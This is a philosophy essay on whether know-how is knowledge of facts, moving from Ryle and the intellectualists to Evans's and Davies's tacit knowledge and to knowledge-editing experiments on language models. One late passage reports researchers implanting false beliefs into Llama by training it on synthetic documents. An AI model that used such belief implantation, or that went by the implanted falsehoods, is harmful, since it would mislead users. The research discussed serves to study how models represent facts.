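Block's argument is convincing against the claim that outward dispositions are *sufficient* for intelligence, and it is hard to see why the same wouldn't hold for know-how. The argument gives us little reason to doubt ordinary skilled people. No brain could store a table of all a good cyclist's responses, so a cyclist who keeps coping with new situations must be producing her responses in some more compact way. But this means that her behaviour impresses us partly because of what it suggests about how she produces it.

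### Whether a disposition explains anything

Saying that a cyclist stays upright because she has a disposition to stay upright sounds empty. A would-be doctor in a play by Molière gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

Such an explanation is still somewhat informative. Ryle compared two explanations of a broken window. "Because a stone hit it" identifies the event that caused the break, while "because it was brittle" describes the glass and lets us predict what would happen if another stone hit it. In the same way, attributing the soldier's bull's eye to marksmanship rules out luck and lets us predict his next shots. But it explains no more than that, since, as Block notes, brittleness for Ryle is only the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking.

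Daniel Dennett defends Ryle's approach in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* by comparing a mental state to a bank balance. Having money in the bank means that the bank would honour your payments up to a certain amount, give you cash from its machines, and so on indefinitely. How the bank keeps track of this is a "wires and pulleys" question for technicians, and customers don't need to know the answer.

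This is a good defence as long as we only want to know what someone can do. But with a bank balance, we also need to explain why so many of these arrangements change together when a salary arrives. They all depend on one record. If a clerk enters the wrong figure there, the bank will treat the customer wrongly in many ways at once. When the parts of a skill improve or fail together, we may want to know whether they too depend on something that can be wrong.

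### Adding intention or understanding

Some philosophers keep the idea of a disposition but specify what has to guide it. Kieran Setiya, whom Small quotes, holds that know-how is "being disposed to act on the relevant intention when one has it". He doesn't think this implies that you would succeed if you intended to. That fits Paul Snowdon's example in which cooks still know how to make Christmas pudding after an explosion destroys the world's supply of sugar, even though nobody can make it any more.

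An intention has content, since it is about doing a particular thing, so Setiya's account brings some content back in. But this content concerns the goal and may not include the method. A beginner who falls into a pool can have exactly the same intention to swim as an Olympic champion. The beginner lacks the champion's disposition, which connects the intention with the right movements, and the account leaves open whether this disposition has any content of its own. It is also unclear whether the account excludes Susie, because she intends to annoy Joe and does annoy him. To exclude her, the account would have to add that acting on an intention means succeeding in roughly the way one had in mind.

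In *Know-how as Competence*, Löwenstein (2017) argues that know-how is a complex ability to do an activity well because one's understanding of what it takes guides what one does. This requires more than an intention. It requires ability, understanding and knowledge of facts, and none of these is enough alone. In his view, both intellectualists and their opponents mistake one of these requirements for the whole of know-how.

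This excludes Susie, who misunderstands what it takes to annoy Joe. It also fully restores content to know-how, because an understanding of what an activity takes can be mistaken. But it is hard to say how much a skilled person must understand. A catcher understands that she has to reach the place where the ball comes down, and she can tell a good catch from a clumsy one. If that is enough, she has know-how on Löwenstein's account, but this understanding doesn't explain how she gets to the ball. If she must also understand the method that guides her running, most of the people in the catching experiments would not count as knowing how to catch.

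### Whether a disposition can be about something

Perhaps a skill doesn't need a second state to give it content because it is already about something, which is how Farkas sees the sailor's skill. Skilled action takes some conscious control, so it involves the mind. Farkas compares this involvement with love. Philosophers disagree about whether love consists of attitudes such as beliefs, but they all agree that it is directed at the loved one. Likewise, intellectualists should agree that knowing how to sail is directed at sailing, even though they also think it consists in knowing a fact.

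Many things besides thoughts may be directed at something. U. T. Place and George Molnar argued that every disposition is directed at its manifestation, the event in which it shows itself. A glass's fragility is directed at breaking, even if the glass never breaks. This seems similar to a thought about a unicorn, which is about something that doesn't exist. Philosophers had often treated such directedness as the mark of the mental. Place concluded that it is instead the mark of the dispositional, and Molnar called the directedness of physical dispositions "physical intentionality".

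If they are right and directedness is all that intentionality requires, then fragility is an intentional state. We could accept that, but then a cyclist's know-how would be intentional only in the sense that a wine glass's fragility is. Farkas could reply that she means the direction of a *mind*, which glasses don't have. But the sailor's mind may be directed at the sails because she sees them and intends to trim them, which leaves open whether her skill is itself about anything.

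Fragility does not allow for error. Abilities are closer to know-how because people can exercise them badly. A pianist who hits a wrong note, for example, is still playing the piano. Heering, in *Failure and Success in Agency*, rejects the view that we exercise an ability only when we succeed, because agency also often consists in making mistakes, such as spilling water or misremembering lines.

Even so, failing at something is different from being wrong about it. A fielder might judge a high ball correctly but slip on wet grass and miss the catch, though she wasn't mistaken about the ball. Another might misjudge the ball and stop five metres short, but catch it anyway because a gust of wind blows it into her hands. If these descriptions are right, something in each fielder was correct or incorrect about the ball, whether or not she caught it.

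Ryle could say that the second fielder stopped where she would usually have missed the ball, without mentioning an inner mistake. To show that her know-how has content, we would need to find a state that guided her running, say what it was about, and explain why it was wrong even though she caught the ball.

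## Know-how as knowledge of a fact grasped in a practical way

Intellectualists think the state that guides a fielder is knowledge of a fact. In 2001 Stanley and Williamson proposed that she knows how to catch a high ball if there is some way of catching it, *w*, and she knows that *w* is a way for her to catch it. Her know-how then has content that can be true or false, and she can know it only if it is true. A fielder whose method works only when a gust of wind helps has a false belief about how to catch, even when she catches the ball.

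On this proposal, a person needs to know only one way to do something, just as someone with a single recipe knows how to make pasta. But it must be a way for *her* to do it. A ski instructor may know how other people do a stunt without knowing how to do it herself.

### Two arguments for intellectualism

Stanley and Williamson argued from the grammar of English that know-how is knowledge of a fact. If Mary knows where her piano is, she knows the answer to a question, and that answer is a fact. The same is true if she knows who can play it or what to do in an emergency. "Mary knows how to play the piano" seems to have the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question of how she could play it.

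Other languages make this less convincing. In French, *Marie sait nager* literally means "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Stanley replied that the "how" is there but unspoken. That reply doesn't work for Russian, which has a separate verb, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for knowing, but doesn't know how to play it, using *umet'*. The English phrase "know how" may therefore cover two different states.

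In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Carlotta Pavese answers that the first half of the Russian sentence can mean that John knows how people in general play the piano. If it meant that he knows how he himself could play, the whole sentence would be a contradiction. She also points out that Italian speakers can't always drop the "how". Without it, the Italian for "Mary knows how to handle her father" means that she knows how to grab hold of him.

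This shows that Russian is compatible with intellectualism, but it doesn't show that *umet'* reports knowledge of a fact. Grammar is also only indirect evidence about what goes on in a fielder, and Pavese herself thinks the best case for intellectualism lies elsewhere.

That case starts from things we do on purpose. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that if you do something on purpose, you know how to do it. According to many theories of action, acting on purpose also requires a plan, which includes a belief about the means. The philosopher John Gibbons argued that this belief has to be knowledge, because someone who cuts the right wire by luck hasn't defused the bomb on purpose. So whenever you act on purpose, you have both know-how and knowledge of the means. Intellectualists explain this simply, by saying that the know-how consists in the knowledge of the means.

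Pavese supports the argument with the story of Miriam, who has been blind since birth, is brilliant with numbers and has never heard of chess. She learns the rules of chess translated into algebra. Then she gains her sight, sits down at a chessboard and finds two ways of matching the algebra to the pieces. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen swap roles. She can follow either set of rules perfectly and lacks only the fact of which game is chess. Until someone tells her, she can't play chess on purpose and doesn't know how to play it.

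Kieran Setiya objects that we can do simple things on purpose without believing that we can do them. A patient who has recovered from a paralysing injury, but doesn't believe it, may still try to clench her fist and succeed. Pavese replies that the patient must give herself some chance of success, and that a degree of confidence can count as knowledge. This saves the argument by requiring very little knowledge.

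Even if Setiya is wrong, the view faces another problem. Glick points out in *Practical modes of presentation* that nobody can regret something without believing that it happened, yet regret is not a kind of belief. In the same way, know-how may always require knowledge of a fact without consisting in it. Miriam's story shows only that know-how sometimes requires such knowledge.

### The swimmer

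Suppose you can't swim, and an instructor points to someone in the pool and says, "That is a way you could swim too." She is right and you believe her. You now know, of that way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim, but you still can't swim.

Stanley and Williamson raised this problem themselves, and answered that you have to know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. People can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star, for example, without realising that these are the same planet. The way someone thinks of a thing can also affect what he does. If John sees his own reflection with its trousers on fire and takes it for another man, he may feel sorry for the man, but he will only drop to the ground and roll once he thinks of the man as himself. Similarly, you and the swimmer both think of the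 same way of swimming, but only she thinks of it practically.

Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, argues that we need ways of thinking to explain much more than skill, including what we learn when we learn who someone is. But he also considers solving the swimming problem without a special practical way of thinking. "You could swim that way" may mean that you could do it after some lessons or that you could do it as you are now. Perhaps know-how requires knowing that you could do it as you are now, which isn't true of someone who has never learned.

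According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glick replies with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how to swim. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before and learns that she can swim that way in her present physical state. Her body hasn't changed, so this is true, but she too would drown. Intellectualists therefore seem to need the practical way of thinking after all.

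Critics complain that nobody has explained what it is to grasp a fact in a practical way. We can easily understand that John would save himself if he thought of the man in the mirror as himself. But suppose Joe can wiggle his ears and Fred can't, and someone reliable tells Fred that Joe's way would work for him too. If Fred still can't do it, Glick says, nobody would be tempted to explain his failure by saying that he isn't thinking about ear-wiggling in the right way.

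Glick also suspects that intellectualists reverse the order of explanation. A pianist can think of a difficult run of notes as "*these* movements" while her fingers are making them, but she can make them only because she already knows how to play the run. If so, thinking of the run in this way is a result of her know-how and can't be what her know-how consists in.

### Practical thought as a program

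Pavese's *Practical Senses* gives a more definite account by comparing a practical way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task into smaller and smaller steps until it reaches operations the system can carry out directly. On this model, someone thinks of a task practically if she represents it through instructions that end in operations she can perform. Different programs can produce the same result, just as "the morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet.

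One way to multiply 13 by 12 is with a machine that can do only three things: add 13 to a running total, take 1 off a counter, and detect when the counter reaches zero. It starts with the total at 0 and the counter at 12. After one round, the total is 13 and the counter is at 11, and after two rounds they are at 26 and 10. After twelve rounds, the counter reaches zero and the machine stops with a total of 156.

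Another method is to keep halving the 12, ignoring any remainder, and doubling the 13:

| Halve | Double | Add to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | no |
| 6 | 26 | no |
| 3 | 52 | yes |
| 1 | 104 | yes |

The answer is the sum of the doubled numbers next to an odd number, 52 + 104 = 156. This works because twelve 13s are the same as six 26s, or three 52s. Three doesn't divide evenly by two, so we set one 52 aside and combine the other two into 104.

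The machine can run only the repeated-addition program, because none of its operations doubles or halves a number. If someone painted correct instructions for doubling and halving on its case, the machine still couldn't follow them. According to Pavese's model, you are in the same position when you watch the swimmer. You have a correct idea of what she is doing, but it doesn't break down into movements you can make and combine.

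The set of basic operations can grow. Pavese's *Practical Representation* compares the system that controls our movements to an electronic keyboard. One keyboard plays four notes when someone presses four keys in turn, while another has a button that plays all four. Psychologists have found that, with practice, a sequence of movements that a learner has to assemble piece by piece eventually becomes a single command. Likewise, a machine that can add any number to itself could store "add it to itself" as a new operation and would then be able to double.

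This helps intellectualists answer another of Ryle's objections, that we learn skills gradually but facts all at once. If learning to swim means building up a practical grasp of a way of swimming, it will take time, even though the swimmer ends up knowing a fact.

But the comparison has a weakness because, as Pavese admits, we can explain how the keyboard works without saying that its buttons represent anything. She thinks the commands in our own motor system are different, and bases this on theories of how the brain controls movement. We can't conclude that a system has states with content just because it runs through a series of commands.

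### Whether ability comes back in

In 2002 John Koethe objected that Stanley and Williamson's account is circular because their "practical mode of presentation" is know-how under another name. If thinking practically of a way to swim means knowing how to carry it out, then they have said only that someone knows how to swim if she knows that *w* is a way for her to swim *and knows how to do w*.

The program model avoids this circle by explaining multiplication only in terms of adding and counting. Another program, made of still smaller operations, may explain how the machine adds. Eventually, though, we reach operations that the system just performs. These can't require know-how as well, or Ryle's regress would start again.

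On this model, however, know-how still requires ability. Someone who can perform every step and put the steps together can do the whole task, so a practical grasp of swimming guarantees the ability to swim. Early intellectualists wanted to separate know-how from ability, and said that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. Pavese and other recent intellectualists accept that the two go together, provided that having an ability means that one would succeed if one tried in suitable conditions. The pianist still has the ability in this sense, because she would play well if she had arms.

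This account therefore relies openly on ability, which weakens intellectualism somewhat. You and the swimmer know the same fact about the same way of swimming, and differ only in that her grasp of it ends in things she can do. Ryle would also have said that the difference lies in what she can do. In a footnote, Glick raises the related worry that if know-how is knowledge of a fact plus something else, the something else may explain everything interesting about it.

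Whether someone knows the fact still matters in some cases. It explains why Miriam doesn't yet know how to play chess, and why Susie doesn't know how to annoy Joe, because she has no idea that tapping on her cigarette box would do it.

However, having a program isn't enough for knowing a fact. A pocket calculator runs a program that breaks down into operations it can perform, but few people would say it knows that the program is a way to multiply. Intellectualists need a person to have a belief about her method as well as a method she can carry out, and many skilled people don't seem to have such a belief.

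### Facts that skilled people can't state

If you know that Turin is in Italy, you can say so. Critics of intellectualism argue that you should be able, at least in principle, to state any fact you know. Since skilled people often can't state how they do things, these critics conclude that their know-how can't be knowledge of facts.

Jerry Fodor (1968) and, more recently, Robert Stalnaker answered that knowing how to do something is different from knowing how to explain it. This breaks with a long tradition. Pavese notes in *The Epistemology of Skills* that Aristotle expected a craftsman to be able to teach his craft. Fodor's distinction fits the surgeons, who evidently knew many of the steps they left out when teaching.

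Fodor's distinction doesn't fit the catchers as well. Most of them couldn't even pick out the right description of their own gaze, which we would expect them to recognise if they knew the relevant fact. The distinction also doesn't favour intellectualism, because Ryle too thought that performing and explaining are separate skills.

Stanley argues that there is always some way to put know-how into words. His example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers. The boxer can still act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." What he says is true and he knows it. We often rely on pointing to express ordinary knowledge too, as when a plumber picks up a wrench and says, "This is the tool for the job."

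The boxer has demonstrated his method without putting it into words, so he hasn't met the demand that he *state* what he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty, that he may act out only part of the method on any one occasion. A few punches at the air don't show what he would do if his opponent dropped his guard or began to tire, which is also part of the method. If he insists that "this" means the whole method, it seems to do so only because he already knows how to continue, which is Glick's worry about the pianist again.

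Some intellectualists appeal instead to practical concepts, which are ways of thinking about a task that guide someone in doing it but needn't correspond to any words. If the fact a swimmer knows includes such a concept, we shouldn't expect her to be able to state it. Practical concepts would seem ad hoc if the only reason to believe in them were that they rescue intellectualism, so Pavese (2021), in *Practical Concepts and Productive Reasoning*, argues on independent grounds that we need them to explain how people reason about producing things.

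We can normally use a concept in many different thoughts. A swimmer might use her wordless concept of a stroke to judge that it would be useless in rough surf, or to plan to switch to it after the turn. Calling it a concept makes sense if she can do this, but adds little to saying that she has the ability if she can only use it to perform the stroke. Yet the more freely she can think with it, the harder it is to understand why she wouldn't recognise a correct description of the stroke. Practical concepts therefore better explain why some people can't describe their skill than why the catchers confidently misdescribe theirs.

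### Batters who think they watch the ball

Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson use such mistakes to argue against intellectualism. Coaches tell baseball players to keep their eye on the ball, and most batters presumably think they watch it all the way to the bat. This is physically impossible when the ball is fast. According to calculations published in 1984, when a ball travelling at 60 miles an hour is 5.5 feet from the plate, the batter's gaze would have to turn at 1,100 degrees a second to keep up. A professional's gaze doesn't seem to turn faster than 150 degrees a second.

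Good batters follow the ball for a while, then jump their gaze ahead to a point on its path. When the ball has passed that point, they jump ahead again to where they expect to hit it. Batters make these jumps, called anticipatory saccades, without knowing it, and most would probably deny making them.

Brownstein and Michaelson argue that this is a problem for intellectualists. Professional batters surely know how to hit a baseball. If intellectualism is true, they know that the way they hit it is a way for them to hit it, and knowing something normally requires believing it. But the way they hit it includes jumping their gaze ahead of the ball, and they don't believe that they do this. In fact, they sincerely believe something incompatible with it.

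Intellectualists could say that knowledge doesn't require belief. Berit Brogaard, for example, holds that an ability can itself be a state of knowledge. But Ryle's followers also think know-how is an ability that requires no belief, so it is unclear what they and Brogaard would still disagree about.

It is more natural to say that batters have two beliefs, a false one that they talk about and a true one that guides their eyes. People sometimes have inconsistent beliefs. The true belief might also be less detailed than Brownstein and Michaelson assume. A batter may believe only that watching the ball "like this" is a way to hit it, which is true whatever her eyes are doing. This account is easier to accept, but the belief doesn't specify where to look, so it can't explain why her gaze lands in the right place.

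### Belief as a disposition to act

Whether batters can have a belief that they would deny depends on what a belief is. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, observes that we connect belief with both what people say and what they do. When these conflict, only one can settle what someone believes. (The theories in his title are those on which speech settles it, which is a different view from intellectualism about know-how.) *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* holds that action settles it. On this view, someone who says the working poor deserve as much respect as the highly paid doesn't fully believe it unless he also behaves accordingly.

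Stalnaker similarly defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if it and your other beliefs were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Athena, who catches ball after ball on purpose by some method *m*. She is disposed to do what *m* prescribes, and if *m* is a way for her to catch the ball, doing so will get her what she wants. By this definition, she believes that *m* is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she says when asked.

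Brownstein and Michaelson reply that beliefs respond to evidence. If you pick up a milk carton and it weighs almost nothing, you stop believing that there is milk in it. But when some of the best hitters in baseball, including Barry Bonds and Albert Pujols, faced the softball pitcher Jennie Finch, they couldn't make contact, even though a softball is larger than a baseball and Finch throws more slowly than the pitchers they were used to. The hitters had overwhelming evidence that their usual way of watching the ball wasn't working, but they kept missing. Brownstein and Michaelson conclude that the hitters needed practice rather than new beliefs.

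An intellectualist could answer that the hitters did change their minds but had no practical grasp of any other way to watch the ball. This is plausible on the ordinary view of belief. It is awkward for someone who defines belief by action, because the hitters kept acting as if the old method worked. By that definition, they may have still believed in it even as they kept missing.

The definition also brings intellectualism very close to the view it was supposed to replace. If believing a fact is being disposed to act in certain ways, then Athena's knowledge of how to catch is largely a disposition, as Ryle said. Stalnaker accepts this and thinks intellectualists about know-how should give up the intellectual picture of belief and knowledge in general.

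Some of the contrast survives, because Stalnaker's definition covers *all* of a person's desires. Suppose a gambler bribes Athena to miss the next catch while appearing to try. If she has a belief about how to catch, she can use it to set off slightly late and end up a metre short, but a mere disposition to run the right way when she wants the ball won't help her fake a miss. So we can tell a belief from a simple disposition by whether it serves more than one goal. But this test doesn't distinguish intellectualists from Ryle, who thought that skill shows itself in many ways. He held, for instance, that a chess player can show she knows how to play just by seeing the right move, even if she doesn't make it.

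Ryle and the intellectualist still disagree about whether Athena is right or wrong about anything. Suppose gravity became slightly weaker, as it sometimes did in the virtual reality experiment by Aguado and López-Moliner, and she ran to the wrong place. An intellectualist can say that she had a false belief about how to catch the ball. Ryle can say that her disposition suits normal gravity. Both would predict the same run, and defining belief by action gives no further evidence for choosing between them.

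Block's lookup-table machine is also a problem for intellectualists who use this definition. A lookup-table robot that caught balls as well as Athena, and deliberately dropped them as convincingly, would apparently have the same beliefs about catching as she does. Pavese's model might exclude it, because a table of stored responses is a different program from one that works out where to run. But we couldn't tell which program a fielder was using by watching her catch, any more than we could tell from the answer 156 whether a machine had been adding or doubling.

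## Tacit knowledge as one internal cause behind many performances

Two fielders could run different programs and still make the same catches, and the same difficulty arises with speech. English speakers can tell that "the dog chased a cat" is a proper sentence and "chased dog a the cat" isn't, and they can do this with sentences they have never heard before. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested that people are guided by knowledge of their language's grammatical rules, even though they can't put those rules into words.

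In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged the idea that tacitly known rules cause what a speaker says. Many different sets of rules fit everything she says and accepts, and if she can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set hers. Her behavior may fit the rules without being caused by them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises a similar doubt about a cyclist rounding a corner, whose path fits equations that she doesn't need to know.

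A new case can sometimes show which of two rules a system follows. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may go by ear shape, pointed or floppy, or by pupil shape, slitted or round. Its answer to a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which. But some sets of rules agree on every possible case, so no new case can distinguish them. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans used a tiny language to show how we could still find out which rules a speaker has.

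### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names, *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, and ten predicates, *F*, *G*, *H* and so on. A sentence is a predicate followed by a name. If *a* stands for John, *b* for Harry, *F* for being bald and *G* for being happy, then *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy. There are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences.

Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. We could write down what the sentences mean as a list of 100 statements, one for each sentence. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes an alternative that needs only 21. Ten statements give the person each name stands for, ten give the condition each predicate expresses, and one is the rule that a sentence is true if the person named meets the condition. Each sentence has the same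 meaning under both versions.

Now imagine two speakers, Ann and Beth. Ann has 100 separate internal states, each of which lets her understand one sentence. Beth has one state for each word, so two states work together whenever she understands a sentence, and each state helps her understand ten sentences. Ann and Beth would give the same answer to any question about what a sentence means.

Ann and Beth differ in how much they lose when a state is damaged. If Ann loses one state, she stops understanding one sentence, but if Beth loses her state for *a*, she stops understanding all ten sentences about John (*Fa*, *Ga*, *Ha* and so on). If Beth also loses her state for *F*, she stops understanding 19 sentences in total (ten about John and ten about baldness, with *Fa* in both groups), while Ann would lose only two sentences if she lost two states.

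Ann and Beth also learn differently. Suppose a teacher explains just those 19 sentences to a beginner. Because the sentences contain every word in the language, a beginner who learns as Beth does can work out the other 81 by herself, while one who learns as Ann does needs 81 more lessons.

Evans answered Quine that the word-by-word rules belong to Beth because her internal states are divided up the same way as the rules. He called this tacit knowledge and described it as a set of dispositions. Unlike Ryle, he took a disposition to be an underlying state that *causes* the behaviour.

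Evans expected brain science to settle the question, with patterns of learning and loss as strong evidence in the meantime. Wright thinks this is backwards, because we would use those patterns to decide how to divide up the brain's states. Neither approach requires asking Beth to describe a rule.

### Twenty states or twenty-one

Wright noticed that the word-by-word theory has 21 statements, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. The principle for combining words has no state of its own because of how Evans defined the others. To know the name *a* tacitly is to be disposed, given that you also know some predicate, to judge correctly what the two mean together. Someone with that disposition already combines words properly, so a separate state for the principle would add nothing.

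A theory with exactly 20 statements is possible if we build the combining into the predicates. "*F* expresses being bald" becomes "*F* followed by a name is true if the person named is bald." In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, asked whether this five per cent difference could matter. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he looked for the answer in how speakers revise what they know. Suppose everyone begins to use *Fa* to deny that John is bald, and treats all the other sentences likewise. A speaker with a separate state for combining could reinterpret the whole language by changing that one state, whereas a speaker with combining built into each predicate would have to change ten.

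| What the speaker has | States | Sentences lost with one state |
|---|---|---|
| A state for each sentence | 100 | 1 |
| A state for each word | 20 | 10 |
| A state for each word and one for combining | 21 | 10, or all 100 |

Wright also asked why we should describe any of these states in terms of meaning. We could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. That would predict the same losses without implying that the state has anything to do with whom *a* stands for.

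Davies invented a case that shows why this worry is serious. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, like Ann, but in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need a supply of nutrients. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all ten sentences about John at once, just as Beth would. Yet she has no state for the name, and she loses the sentences together only because their cells share a nutrient supply.

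Davies's diagnosis was that the supply of nutrients doesn't respond to the information in the cells, and considering revision helps here too. If people start using *a* for Harry, Beth can learn this from one sentence and then understand the other nine correctly, whereas the speaker with the grid has to change ten cells. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* suggests that someone could invent a mechanism that spreads revisions without responding to that information either. That may be possible, but the mechanism would have to give all ten sentences the *right* new meaning, and one that did so reliably would be hard to distinguish from a state for the name.

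### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies turned the idea into a test for neural networks. Budding explains it with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". To have tacit knowledge, it must meet three conditions:

1. Semantic description: we can describe its inputs and outputs as being about something, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris.
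2. Causal systematicity: when many of its responses follow a common pattern, one internal component helps to produce them all. A single component might lie behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower, for instance, and another behind every answer about the Brandenburg Gate.
3. Syntactic structure: the inputs that follow the pattern share some physical property that brings the component into play. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here. The property works like the shape of a key, which opens the lock whatever the key is for.)

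If tacit knowledge of a rule is a single internal cause behind many performances, then having it takes more than behaving as the rule describes, but the rule need not be written down inside the system. Block's lookup-table machine lacks this causal systematicity because it has a separate entry for every conversation.

Davies thought that many neural networks would fail too. In a distributed network, a pattern of activity across many units stands for coffee, rather than any single unit. The pattern changes with the context, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns. If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that one component will process them all.

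### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding argues that language models come close enough to meeting the condition of syntactic structure. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She therefore weakens the condition so that inputs needn't share an identical property, as long as those with similar meanings have similar embeddings and the network can process them in the same way.

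Two similar inputs might still go through different components, so their similarity alone doesn't show that one internal cause produces both responses. Budding admits that a shared cause is hard to check for directly, and relies on experiments in which researchers changed a fact inside a model.

Kevin Meng and colleagues carried out the main experiment in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its internal activity until it stopped correctly completing sentences like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activity bit by bit until the right answer came back. Restoring activity in certain middle layers mattered most. They then rewrote the weights of one of those layers so that the model would give a different location for the tower.

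This resembles the test of what Ann and Beth lose. If one component produces every answer about where the tower is, changing it should change them all, whereas if the network has memorised each sentence separately, only one answer should change. Meng and colleagues found that their edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left other facts alone. When they edited the model to place the tower in Berlin, it wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate when walking there. Budding concludes that the edited layer works as a common cause, and calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

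The arithmetic of the edit makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The layer takes in a list of numbers **k**, which stands roughly for "Eiffel Tower", and multiplies it by a grid of weights *W* to produce another list, *W***k**, which stands roughly for what the model associates with the tower. The researchers want one particular input, **k\***, to produce a new output, **v\***. The simplest way to do this is to replace *W* with

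*W*′ = *W* + (**v\*** − *W***k\***)**k\***ᵀ / (**k\*** · **k\***)

With these weights, **k\*** produces exactly **v\***. The output for any other input **k** shifts by the same amount multiplied by

(**k\*** · **k**) / (**k\*** · **k\***)

which measures how far **k** resembles **k\***. Suppose **k\*** is (1, 2). A paraphrase that reaches the layer as (1, 1.8) gets 4.6/5, or 92%, of the change. An unrelated input that arrives as (2, −1) gets none of it. (The actual method adds a correction to protect other facts.)

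So an edit like this spreads to similar inputs whatever the network was doing before. This spread is good evidence that paraphrases have similar representations by the time they reach the layer, which is what Budding's weakened condition requires. But it doesn't show that the layer was already the single source of the model's answers, because the researchers may have created a common cause rather than found one.

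Budding herself reports a result that supports this suspicion. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a model in other places changed a fact about as well as editing it where the fact seemed to be stored. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers. That is possible, but a fact looks less like a single cause the more widely it is spread.

### How far the edits reach

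Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Berlin will also conclude that it is in Germany. Later experiments found that edited models often fail to make such inferences. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes RippleEdits, a test of 5,000 edits that covers related facts as well as the edited one. Methods that rewrite weights averaged less than 50%, and they did particularly badly on questions that required logic or a combination of facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that even answers about the edited fact can get worse when people ask natural questions, the model answers freely, or researchers make several edits in a row.

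The old fact may also remain in the model. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), edits to many different facts rely on the same side effect, in which the model's attention mechanism (the part that selects which earlier words to use) focuses too strongly on some of those words. Blocking a small set of weights removes this effect and can bring back the original answers, even for facts that weren't used to choose the weights. This suggests that an edit overrides the old answer without erasing it. If so, Meng and colleagues didn't find and replace the one state behind the old answer, which is what we would do if we changed Beth's state for *a*.

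In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, 24 false beliefs, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested it on tasks where the false fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A more recent method of rewriting weights failed badly on these tasks, often giving the model one consequence of the false fact without the rest.

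Training worked much better. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted, and trained Llama on them along with ordinary web pages. The trained model usually applied the fact in the indirect tasks and defended it in arguments, unless it was as absurd as a new law of gravity. But because this kind of training can change weights anywhere in the network, it provides less evidence than the other methods about whether a single component lies behind the imitated belief.

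These failures don't refute Budding, because Davies's test is always relative to a pattern. One component could produce every answer about where the tower is without producing answers about what country it is in. But the failures do limit what she can claim. There is some evidence that language models have a common cause behind different ways of phrasing a fact, but the editing experiments give little reason to think that the same cause also produces answers about what follows from the fact.

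### Whether to call it knowledge

A state that affects only one kind of answer doesn't look much like a belief. Stich (1978) made this point about people in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. He called the states behind our grammatical judgements "subdoxastic" because they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

In one of Stich's examples, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of the same face, with the pupils enlarged in one. The men regularly found that photograph more attractive, but couldn't say why and generally couldn't point to any difference. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, but Stich thinks we are right not to call it a belief, for two reasons.

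People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. The men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief rather than discovered one they already had.

The other reason is that beliefs combine freely to produce further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. Even if the rule is stored in the part of you that processes language, you won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, whereas a linguist who *believes* that the rule holds will conclude it at once.

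The catchers studied by Reed and colleagues seem to be in the same position. They believed that their gaze would come down again, and if some state in them registers how their gaze moves and guides their running, it did not correct that belief. Stich would call such a state subdoxastic, even if it guides them well.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman counted more states as beliefs than Stich does. He argued that we infer distance from what reaches our eyes, and that we infer things only from what we believe, so even the stimulation of the retina counts as a belief. Stich accepts that inference may start from retinal stimulation, but concludes that it isn't limited to beliefs. The dispute is about more than a word, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new name for the ones that people can report and reason with.

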